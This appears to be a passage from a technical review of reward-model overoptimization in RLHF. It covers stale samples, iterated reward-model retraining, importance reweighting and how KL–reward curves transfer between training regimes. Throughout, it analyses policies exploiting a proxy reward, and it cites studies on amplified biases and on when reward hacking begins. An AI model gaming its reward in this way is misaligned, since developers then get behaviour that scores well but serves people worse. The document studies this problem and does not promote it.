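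GRPO tolerated stale samples much better in the GGPO experiments, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter base model and the N-mini-batch design, with N between 8 and 128, in runs of 8,000 updates. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks barely changed up to N = 64, then fell from about 43% to 39.0% at N = 128. Truncated importance weights raised accuracy at N = 128 only to 40.7%, while GGPO stayed at about 46% throughout. The average sample at N = 128 is 63.5 updates old, so this is a milder test than a fixed lag of 128 updates. But Song and colleagues saw GRPO collapse within 320 updates at S = 32, whereas here it lasted for thousands of updates at N = 64. The number of updates between refreshes is clearly not enough to predict stability.

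AGRO, one of the losses in that comparison, minimizes the variance of the KL-adjusted reward, so it is essentially the trajectory balance loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used for summaries. Performance with AGRO fell 4.2 points between N = 8 and N = 128, so old samples can hurt training even when the loss needs no importance weights.

Hu and colleagues tested COPC on mathematics with tools and on answering questions with a search engine. The table gives average accuracy.

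| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without explicit correction | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| AReaL | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

On search, COPC stayed stable while most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. Removing the advantage correction also led to a sharp late decline, which suggests that limiting the weights is not always enough. In a test on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, COPC reached similar final accuracy with lags from 8 to 64 updates. The plot for this test has no curves for the other methods, so it doesn't show how much COPC's corrections contribute to its tolerance of a 64-update lag.

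### Would a better correction bring exploitation sooner?

In all these experiments, the reward is for correct answers to problems with known solutions, so there is no proxy–gold gap to measure, as in the reasoning experiments on reuse. The results show that old samples can destabilize training, but they give no direct evidence about overoptimization. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* lists richer rewards as future work.

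The preference-training runs described earlier do have a learned reward model and a separate measure of quality, but they are much less demanding tests. In the stable online runs with 8-billion-parameter policies, no sample was more than 9 updates old. Bartoldson and colleagues used older samples, but only with a 410-million-parameter policy.

There is a good argument that better corrections for staleness would bring exploitation sooner. These corrections all try to recover the gradient of expected reward under the current policy, and the reward in preference training is a proxy. A perfect correction would make a stale run behave like a fresh one, and fresh runs overoptimize. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs, stale and fresh policies followed the same curve, and staleness only slowed progress along it. Removing that delay would take the policy to the curve's peak and past it in fewer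 updates. Preventing collapse has a similar effect, since a run that collapses after 320 updates may never get far enough to overoptimize.

Crude corrections might also restrain exploitation by accident. If the policy has recently adopted a long-winded style that the proxy overrates, responses in that style will have importance weights above 1, and truncating those weights reduces how strongly training reinforces the style. A more accurate correction would restore the full reinforcement. This would fit *ODIN*'s finding that a tighter PPO clip improved quality at a given response length.

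But truncation weakens updates both toward and away from the new style, so if the proxy gives that style a low score, the policy is also harder to train out of it. A noisy update, dominated by one or two responses, can also move the policy in directions that have little to do with reward, which adds KL without adding quality. A less noisy update should therefore give more gold reward for the same KL. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, for example, correcting RLOO with importance weights prevented a loss of quality.

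Both arguments can be right because they concern different comparisons. After the same number of updates, a better-corrected run has probably optimized the proxy further and may well exploit it more. At the same KL divergence, there is little reason to expect it to do worse, and it could do better. The comparison by updates matters most to a developer who trains for a fixed time and watches only the proxy reward. That developer might adopt a better correction, see a smoother and higher reward curve, and end up with a worse policy.

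An experiment could settle this by training against a learned proxy with samples about 64 updates old, once with each correction and once with none. Each run would need to continue well past the peak in gold reward, recording proxy reward, gold reward, response length and KL from the reference policy at every checkpoint.

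## Does it help to keep the reward model's training data fresh?

Even perfectly fresh policy samples don't stop a frozen proxy's own comparisons from ageing as the policy moves away from the starting model.

### How a frozen proxy goes out of date

In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the proxy's accuracy fell as training went on. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because there was only one run per dataset and later pairs may be harder to rank.

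A proxy's ranking accuracy can fall even when its errors haven't grown. Suppose the differences in gold reward within pairs are normally distributed, and the proxy estimates them with independent, normally distributed errors half as large. The proxy then ranks 85% of pairs correctly. If the policy later writes pairs that differ only half as much in quality, the same proxy ranks 75% correctly. Accuracy can also stay the same while errors grow. If the proxy overrates both responses in a pair by the same amount, the gap between proxy and gold reward widens, but the ranking doesn't change.

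Collecting more comparisons from the starting model may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the proxy is too simple to represent people's real preferences, even unlimited data can leave it wrong for the current policy. Training then finds the proxy that best fits preferences over the training responses, which is generally not the one that best fits preferences over later responses.

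For example, suppose that quality rises with length up to 100 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The starting model writes between 40 and 120 words, so the longer response usually wins and the line slopes upwards. A million more comparisons from the same model would give the same line. A policy trained against it would write 150 words, then 200, and the proxy reward would keep rising.

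### New comparisons in every round

The direct remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Xiong, Dong and colleagues note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 collected new comparisons roughly every week.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether fresh data helps, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labelled the pairs. A new proxy then learned from the labels, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The experiment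 compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next, with eight runs for most settings.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the proxy | The newest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds together | All rounds together did best |
| Which reward the policy optimizes | The newest proxy; the mean or minimum of all proxies' scores; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter proxies |
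| Where the policy starts | The supervised model; the previous policy; a point between the previous policy and its own starting point | The supervised model was the most reliable |

When all comparisons were pooled and the policy was restarted each round, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and gold reward at a given KL rose. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The rounds differed most at high KL. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive regardless of which comparisons were used to train the proxy.

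Pooling also increases the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had been trained on 4,000 comparisons, up from 1,000 in the first. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance, so the extra data alone should bring a large benefit. A proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model would have shown how much of the benefit came from freshness, but Wolf and colleagues didn't include one.

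The settings that kept the number of comparisons fixed provide better evidence for freshness. Training the proxy on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse at high KL, even though the first-round proxy was trained on just as many. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds worked slightly better still, so the older comparisons remained useful. This makes sense because a policy that restarts from the supervised model first produces responses like those in the oldest data, and only later produces responses like those in the newest.

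Fresh comparisons also go out of date as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy had drifted past the responses in the proxy's training data. They moved apart fastest in the first round.

Ideally, retraining would eventually stop changing the reward model, because the policy trained against it would no longer write anything that the reward model misjudged. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a point, but only if a small change in the reward model has a small effect on the policy's responses, and with PPO the effect can be large.

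### A damaged policy can spoil the next comparisons

Continuing each round from the latest policy keeps the training that restarting from the supervised model would discard, but it failed when Wolf and colleagues tried it with proxies trained on samples from all rounds. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to learn from. Starting between the latest policy and the previous starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still failed to recover.

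*Alignment Tampering* (2026) points to a related problem with the comparisons themselves. It studies biases that preference training amplifies until nearly every response shows them. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The experimenters added these rankings to the existing data, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy. More rounds reduced the amplification, but also reduced the improvement in the policy's win rate.

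By then almost all of the policy's responses were biased, so in most new pairs both responses had the bias. Such pairs can't teach the reward model that the bias is bad, but they can dilute the older pairs in which only the preferred response was biased. The paper attributes the weaker amplification to this dilution. Comparing new responses with ones from the reference policy should be more informative, because the two would differ in any habits the policy has acquired.

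### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues try to approximate fresh data using the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to generate.

The weight follows from how a comparison comes about. If policy π writes both responses to a prompt x, the probability of recording y_w as the winner over y_l is proportional to

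P(x) · π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x) · P(y_w beats y_l | x).

For the starting policy, π_ref replaces π. Dividing one expression by the other cancels the probability of the prompt. It also cancels the labeller's choice, which depends on the responses and not on which model wrote them. What remains is

w = [ π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ] · [ π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ].

Here the weight multiplies the loss of a separate reward model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues apply the same weight to the DPO loss. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on new pairs from the current policy with real labels.

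In the length example, if the policy now writes about 110 words, reweighting would give most weight to old pairs with both responses near that length. Many of those pairs favour the shorter response, so the refitted line would stop sloping upwards. If the policy wrote 200 words, reweighting couldn't help, because no old pairs would have both responses near that length.

As with importance weights in policy updates, the variance can be very large, and it is worse here because w is the product of the ratios for two whole responses. The bound on the refitted reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. So if the largest weight is 10, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would without weights.

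Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variance by flattening the weights. In the language-model experiments, they replace w with

( w / (0.9 + 0.1w) )^0.001.

A pair's weight never exceeds 1.002, no matter how much more likely the pair has become. If a pair has 100 tokens and each has become 63% less likely, its weight is still about 0.90. The reward model therefore learns from almost the same mixture of comparisons as before.

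### The gold results, and where they come from

An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs for each task and compared the trained policies' responses with those in the dataset. The reward model was refit after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives win rates, which are averages over three runs for the smallest model on summaries and come from a single run in all other cases.

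| Task and policy | PPO with the original proxy | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

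The gains on summaries are large, and extra training doesn't explain them, since PPO used as many samples as the version with two refits. Letting the policy drift further doesn't fully explain them either. Ackermann and colleagues ran PPO with five KL penalty strengths, and none matched their method's trade-off between gold score and KL.

But at each refit, the method also moves the reference of the KL penalty to the latest policy, on the grounds that the new reward model is most accurate there. In a single-run test on Pythia 1B, moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Moving the reference alone therefore gave 7.9 of the 9 points gained with one refit, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. The lead of about 4 points with two refits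 is more convincing, though the comparison run may not have moved its reference as often.

Ackermann and colleagues tried flattening exponents from 0.001, which makes the weights almost equal, to 0.03, which leaves substantial differences. Win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no trend, and all were above PPO's 64.4%. This is another reason to doubt that reweighting is responsible for most of the gain, because if it were, its strength should matter more. They did not test an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights. It might do nearly as well, because a newly trained reward model could make different accidental errors, and the policy would then stop gaining from the old model's errors.

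Refitting the reward model every 10,000 samples instead of every 100,000 kept it more up to date, but the policy had less gold reward at the same KL. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value network, which PPO uses to predict the expected reward, at every refit. They suspect the policy did worse because this network needs time to become accurate again.

The strongest support for the weighting itself comes from their small artificial problem, where an action is a point in two dimensions and the reward model has only four hidden units. They didn't flatten the weights in this experiment. As the policy moved, the original reward model became inaccurate, and true reward rose at first and then fell. Reweighted models were accurate near the current policy, and training against them brought it close to the optimum in three rounds. Reweighting works when the weights are manageable, but the language-model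 results don't establish that it works for long responses.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that trains the reward model on fresh responses, with preference labels inferred from agreement among them. The current policy writes ten answers to a prompt, another model groups those with the same meaning, and an answer from the largest group counts as better than one from outside it. In their implementation, this did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons, including 57.1% against 62.9% for Pythia 1B on summaries. Fresh responses seem to be of little use to a reward model without labels that reliably reflect quality.

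### The theoretical case for new labels

Xiong and colleagues analyze how many true labels online collection needs when the objective includes a KL penalty towards the starting policy. They assume that true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, one policy is optimal for the current reward estimate. A second policy explores by choosing responses whose reward relative to the first policy's is most uncertain, but it may move away from the first only as far as the expected information justifies. Labellers then compare the two policies' responses. After a number of rounds that grows roughly like d log d, at least one of the policies is within ε of the best possible penalized reward, and the total number of comparisons grows like d²/ε². Unlike offline guarantees, this result doesn't require the starting data to cover good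 responses, because the second policy searches for them. The number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward, not that of the language model. However, the theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, so it excludes the kind of error that Ackermann and colleagues describe. It also needs a measure of uncertainty that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network.

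### Fresh responses or fresh comparisons?

An experiment by Xiong and colleagues comes closest to separating the two. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on helpfulness prompts, and a 13-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels. Each method could use about 77,000 gold labels. RSO is a variant of DPO that trains on responses from the starting policy, which a proxy selects and ranks. Its multi-step version repeats this in stages, each time sampling from the newly trained policy.

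| Method | Responses the policy trains on | Source of the labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | – | 0.27 |
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | Gold model | 2.15 |
| RSO | Starting policy | Frozen proxy | 2.25 |
| Multi-step RSO | Latest policy at each stage | Frozen proxy | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO | A third from the fixed dataset, the rest collected over three rounds | Gold model | 2.67 |

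With the proxy reward model frozen, training on newer responses raised gold reward by 0.34. Replacing the proxy's labels with new gold comparisons added another 0.08. The difference was wider in GPT-4's comparisons against offline DPO, where multi-step RSO scored 57% and iterative DPO scored 65%, but these covered only 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. On this evidence, most of the improvement comes from fresh responses, even with a frozen proxy.

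That result concerns how high gold reward can rise. Xiong and colleagues' plots of reward against KL end at each method's best gold reward, so they don't show what happens after the peak, when exploitation lowers gold reward. Their iterative DPO also has no separate reward model, so the new comparisons refresh both the preference data and the responses the policy trains on.

Wolf and colleagues' runs do continue past the peak. In every round, PPO trained on responses the policy had just written and reused them under the same settings. The first round still collapsed at high KL despite these fresh responses, but training the proxy on newer comparisons prevented the collapse. Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs are consistent with this, since using older policy samples slowed training but left the rising part of the curve about the same.

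Fresh comparisons therefore probably matter more than fresh responses for exploitation in the strict sense, while fresh responses do more to help the policy reach its peak. The evidence that fresh comparisons matter more for exploitation comes from very small models, with proxies trained on as few as 1,000 comparisons and almost no KL penalty. A policy can easily exploit its proxy under these conditions. A reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of varied comparisons may benefit less from new ones.

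None of these studies varies the age of the reward model's comparisons independently of the age of the policy's samples. To separate the two effects, a study could retrain the proxy on new comparisons while training the policy on samples that are dozens of updates old. If the age of the comparisons matters more, that policy should learn slowly but keep most of its gold reward at high KL, while a policy trained on fresh samples with a frozen proxy should reach its peak gold reward sooner and then decline.

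## Does a KL–reward curve measured under one sampling regime hold under another?

A new reward model changes the KL–reward curve, because the curve's constants depend on the reward model's size and training data. It is less clear whether the curve changes when only the source of the policy's samples changes. Few developers can measure gold reward throughout every run, so a developer who measured the curve once, with fresh samples, might want to use it to decide how far an asynchronous or offline run can drift.

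A curve could carry over from one regime to another in three senses:

- The same formula fits both regimes, perhaps with different constants.
- The same constants fit too, so gold reward is the same at every KL.
- Gold reward peaks at the same KL.

If the formula and constants are the same under both sampling regimes, gold reward peaks at the same KL, but the peaks can also match when the constants differ. In the reinforcement-learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), doubling both α and β doubles gold reward at every KL without moving the peak. A developer deciding when to stop training mainly needs the peak to be at the same KL under both regimes, and a shared formula alone doesn't guarantee that.

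### Why early data can't locate the peak

The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is

R′(d) = α − β log d − β,

which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where gold reward equals βd. Because of the exponential, a small change in either constant can move the peak a long way. The table compares two regimes with invented constants, both with α = 1.

| | β = 0.30 | β = 0.35 |
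|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at a KL of 4 nats (d = 2) | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| KL at the peak, in nats | 106 | 41 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 3.09 | 2.24 |
| Gold reward at a KL of 106 nats | 3.09 | 1.89 |

At 4 nats the two regimes differ by about 4%, a difference that an experiment could easily miss. But a developer who measured the first curve and used its peak to decide when to stop a run in the second regime would train to 106 nats instead of 41 and lose 16% of the best available gold reward.

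The example keeps α fixed because Gao and colleagues found that, for reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for all proxy sizes and vary only β. Curves that share α but differ in β start close together and separate later. If a change of sampling regime also acts mainly through β, the curves for two regimes could be similar early on and still have very different peaks.

The predicted peak also depends on the formula. If someone measures the first curve only at 1 and 4 nats and fits the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), the fit passes exactly through both points but peaks at about 8 nats instead of 106. This is a concern for offline training, where *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the two formulas fit about equally well. Either formula can roughly locate the peak with data from both sides of it, but an extrapolation from the early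 part of the curve depends heavily on the choice of formula.

Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d) in the reinforcement-learning formula to give it a finite slope at the origin, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

### A KL penalty can move the proxy curve alone

The smallest change of regime is to keep PPO and its samples and vary only the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues did this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early.

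The extra proxy reward therefore only widened the proxy–gold gap. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments, including those behind their published curves. Most preference training uses a penalty, so applying these curves to it depends on their finding that the penalty does not change the gold curve. They caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

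The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may need more steps to get there. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' runs, where the proxy–gold gap at a given KL grew with the penalty and gold reward did not improve. Both could be right for different hyperparameters, but a developer shouldn't assume that a stronger penalty improves the trade-off.

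If the gold curve doesn't depend on the penalty, that would help explain why old samples left PPO's curve unchanged in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments. Staleness may have weakened the penalty in those runs, but a weaker penalty would affect only how far the policy drifts.

PPO also restrains the policy implicitly, by keeping it near the recent copy that generated the samples. Gao and colleagues observed that this implicit restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they don't know why. Staleness and sample reuse alter the restraint because the policy takes more steps before the recent copy is replaced, so either could change the gold curve even if the explicit penalty can't.

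*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) has the opposite limitation, because it compares two online algorithms using only a reward model's score. It introduces KLQ, which learns to estimate the value of each possible next token, and compares it with PPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. For a range of penalty strengths, the paper plots each final policy's score on held-out prompts against its KL. The two algorithms had very similar frontiers, and most of the differences looked like noise. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a curve from one online algorithm to another. But Gao and colleagues showed that a proxy curve can change while the gold curve doesn't, and the reverse may be possible too.

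### Six offline losses with similar peaks

Offline training allows another comparison, in which the data stay fixed and the loss changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, an earlier paper from the team behind the online–offline comparison, tested six losses on Reddit summaries. Three were DPO, IPO and SLiC, and the other three, from the classification literature, were an exponential loss, the Savage loss and a truncated version of IPO's squared loss. For each loss, they trained policies with a wide range of β for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. An 11-billion-parameter gold model compared each checkpoint's summaries with those of a fixed opponent.

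All six losses gave similar curves of gold win rate against KL, which rose and then fell, with similar peaks at about the same KL. But the squared and truncated squared losses did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others did best at about 10. These figures are rough, since the paper also describes a β of about 1 as best for DPO's performance across the whole of training.

The paper's theory partly explains the difference. Each loss is a function f of the margin, and close to the reference policy its regularization strength is proportional to

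β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

The ratio of derivatives is 1 for IPO and 1/2 for DPO, so DPO should need about twice the β for the same regularization. But the ratio is also 1 for the exponential loss, which did best at a β closer to DPO's. The losses' behavior at large margins probably matters too. Once a margin exceeds its target, the squared loss pushes it back down, while the truncated squared loss has no further effect on it. The DPO and exponential losses keep pushing the margin up, though less and less, so they need a larger β to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

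A setting such as β = 1 therefore doesn't carry over between losses, even when the peak KL does. Training loss is also a poor guide to drift. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two DPO runs on UltraFeedback with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One used β = 0.01, and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch onward, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the first run's KL was about 3 to 4 times as high.

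A factor of this size is expected because DPO's loss depends on β times the difference between two log-ratios. Halving β therefore requires log-ratios twice as large for the same loss. Near the reference policy, KL grows roughly with the square of the log-ratios, so it becomes about four times as large. A developer who wants to use a known peak needs to measure KL directly.

Across its two papers, Tang's team found that changing the loss hardly moved the curve when the offline data stayed the same, but that switching from offline to online samples with the same loss raised the win rate at a given KL. Together, these results suggest that the source of the responses matters more than the choice of loss, at least within this family of losses.

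The KL–reward curve can change even when the dataset is fixed. Nguyen and colleagues used importance weights to imitate fresh sampling, which improved the gold win rate at a given KL. This also suggests that the effective distribution of the samples shapes the curve.

### Verdicts for each change of regime

The table applies the three senses to each comparison. Most of the gaps are in the last column, which matters most for deciding when to stop.

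| What changes | Same formula? | Same constants? | Same peak KL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n to reinforcement learning | No | No | No, reinforcement learning peaks at much higher KL |
| Strength of PPO's KL penalty | Yes | Yes for gold reward, no for proxy reward | Yes, if the run gets that far |
| Loss, with the same offline pairs | Probably | Roughly | Roughly |
| Offline to online samples, with the same loss | Same general shape, but no formula fitted to the online curves | No, online is higher | Not reported |
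| Age of the samples, with PPO | Apparently | Roughly, on the rising part | Not tested |
| Updates per batch, with online DPO | Not tested | Doubtful, since the end points differ | Not tested |

#### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each update started from the policy the previous one had produced.

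The objective probably doesn't explain the difference. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with tilting the reference policy towards high proxy scores. Apart from sampling error, tilting gives the exact optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. As the number of comparisons grew, peak gold reward followed the same law for both methods, with nearly identical fits (R² of 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for tilting with the smallest proxy).

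A tilted policy has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL. If PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, its policy must be far from that optimum, and much of its drift has little to do with reward. Any change in how training moves the policy, including a change in the age of its samples, could plausibly affect how much of this drift occurs.

Aouad and colleagues do prove one result that applies to every method. If the policy's KL is at most K, its average gold reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most

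σ√(2K),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. At 20 nats, that is 6.3 standard deviations. The proof assumes that responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and that the reference policy chooses among them without regard to reward. The bound is a ceiling on the curve and doesn't locate the peak. A KL budget taken from best-of-n would probably stop a PPO run much too early.

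#### Staleness and reuse

Noukhovitch and colleagues' shared PPO curve mostly covers the rising part, which, as the invented example shows, is weak evidence about the peak.

The standard reinforcement-learning curve, from Gao and colleagues, may come from slightly old samples, so it is probably not a fully on-policy baseline for judging staleness. Their settings include 128 mini-batches per PPO epoch, and they plot the fraction of updates that PPO's clip affected. That fraction would be zero if each mini-batch were freshly sampled and used for only one update.

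For reuse, there are only end points, which can't show whether the curve itself changed.

#### Fresh reward models

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what would happen if developers periodically retrained the reward model on new human feedback. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. After k equal rounds, gold reward would be

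R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the peak of the KL–reward curve moves to k² times the original KL and becomes k times as high. For α = 1 and β = 0.35, two rounds would move the peak from 41 to 164 nats. Gao and colleagues expect this prediction to fail once the rounds become short enough.

The failure of Wolf and colleagues' runs that continued from the latest policy suggests that the constants may change in practice. This isn't a clean test, since the first round had already taken the policy well past its peak, but it shows that the policy's state matters as well as its distance from the start.

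The effect of policy size may also differ between regimes. Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak gold reward at almost the same KL and had nearly the same proxy–gold gap. In offline training, the smallest Pythia policy began to decline soonest, so this pattern may not hold there. Two policy sizes are also too few to establish it for reinforcement learning.

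### When two KL figures aren't comparable

Comparing peaks requires a common scale for KL, and published figures differ in several ways.

KL depends on the reference policy. Suppose a trained policy always gives one particular answer to a prompt. The KL is 0.7 nats if the reference gave that answer half the time, and 4.6 nats if the reference gave it 1% of the time. The final policy and its gold reward are the same in both cases. Starting from a different supervised model therefore changes the horizontal axis of the KL–reward curve as well as the policy.

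Some methods also move the reference during training, so KL figures from successive stages can't simply be added. Suppose four stages each move the policy 5 nats from its latest reference, and the policies are normal distributions with equal spread. The final policy's KL from the original reference would be 20 nats if the four moves were at right angles to one another, and 80 nats if they were all in the same direction.

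Papers also differ in whether they report KL per response or per token. The KL figures for the DPO runs with near-identical losses, for example, are per token. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 20 nats and a 400-token answer has 40. If training makes answers longer, KL per response can rise while KL per token stays the same, so which of two runs drifted further can depend on the measure used.

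Perplexity under the reference model is even harder to convert to KL, because it doesn't account for how varied the policy's output is. Nobody can estimate α and β for Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs from their plots and compare them with the values for Gao and colleagues' curves.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual measure, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which many papers call reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses, so it barely changes when the trained policy starts producing a type of response that the reference never produces.

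*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each response is a point on a line. The reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the first version, the trained policy shifts all of them by 0.3. In the second, 5% of its responses instead come from a new cluster 6 standard deviations away.

| Trained policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
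|---|---|---|
| Small shift only | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Small shift, plus 5% of responses from a new cluster | 0.094 | 0.745 |

Moving the cluster further away barely changes forward KL, but reverse KL grows with the square of the distance. Forward KL could therefore fail to reveal that a policy has learned to produce a strange kind of response that the proxy overrates.

For real offline runs, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* plots win rates against both reverse KL and an estimate of forward KL, and they rise and then fall in both plots. The estimate averages the log-ratios of the dataset's preferred responses, assuming that these resemble what the reference policy writes. The general shape of the curve seems to be the same in both directions, but the forward KL at which win rates peak doesn't tell us precisely where they peak in reverse KL.

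### Win rates and reward scores

The vertical axis also varies between papers. Tang and colleagues point out that their win rates can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' reward scores. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it flattens as a policy gets much better than its opponent, while a reward score can keep rising. Constants fitted to one measure therefore don't apply to the other. Constants fitted to win rates also depend on the opponent, since the same policy wins more often against a weak one.

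Even the location of the peak can depend on whether the curve shows average gold reward or win rate. Suppose every response from one checkpoint scores 1 point higher in gold reward than the opponent's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the checkpoint's win rate is 73%. At a later checkpoint, 90% of responses score 2 points higher, but the other 10% score 10 points lower. The average lead has fallen to 0.8 points but the win rate has risen to 79%, so the policy would appear past its peak on a plot of average reward and still improving on a plot of win rate.

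Changing the judge may have a similar effect. In the comparison of six offline losses, most did best at a β of about 10 with the gold model as judge. In a separate experiment on the same task, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as judge, all of them did best at a β between 0.1 and 1. Other settings may also have differed, so the judge isn't necessarily the cause. But a smaller β allows more drift, so the peak may not be at the same KL under both judges.

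### Equal drift, different behavior

Even if KL is measured perfectly, policies can reach the same KL by changing in very different ways. In the toy problem from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the policy with the new cluster has a reverse KL of 0.745. Nearly all its responses are ordinary, but one in twenty is unlike anything in the reference policy's output. A policy with no new cluster would have the same KL if all its responses shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations, which would make them all slightly unusual. A proxy trained on the reference policy's responses might score the shifted responses accurately but be badly wrong about the new cluster.

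At equal KL, an offline policy would plausibly tend to be harmed more by accidental drift and an online policy more by the proxy's errors, so there is no reason to expect gold reward to peak at the same KL in both.

*SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, offers some indirect evidence that the training method matters. Policies with the same starting point began to hack at very different times under different training recipes. A policy that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner, and one that rarely hacked at first could discover an exploit and use it increasingly often. The paper therefore treats onset as a property of the whole recipe. However, it measures when in training hacking begins, not the KL at that point. Some recipes may make the policy drift faster, in which case hacking could still begin at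 a similar KL in all of them. Recording the KL at each onset would test this.
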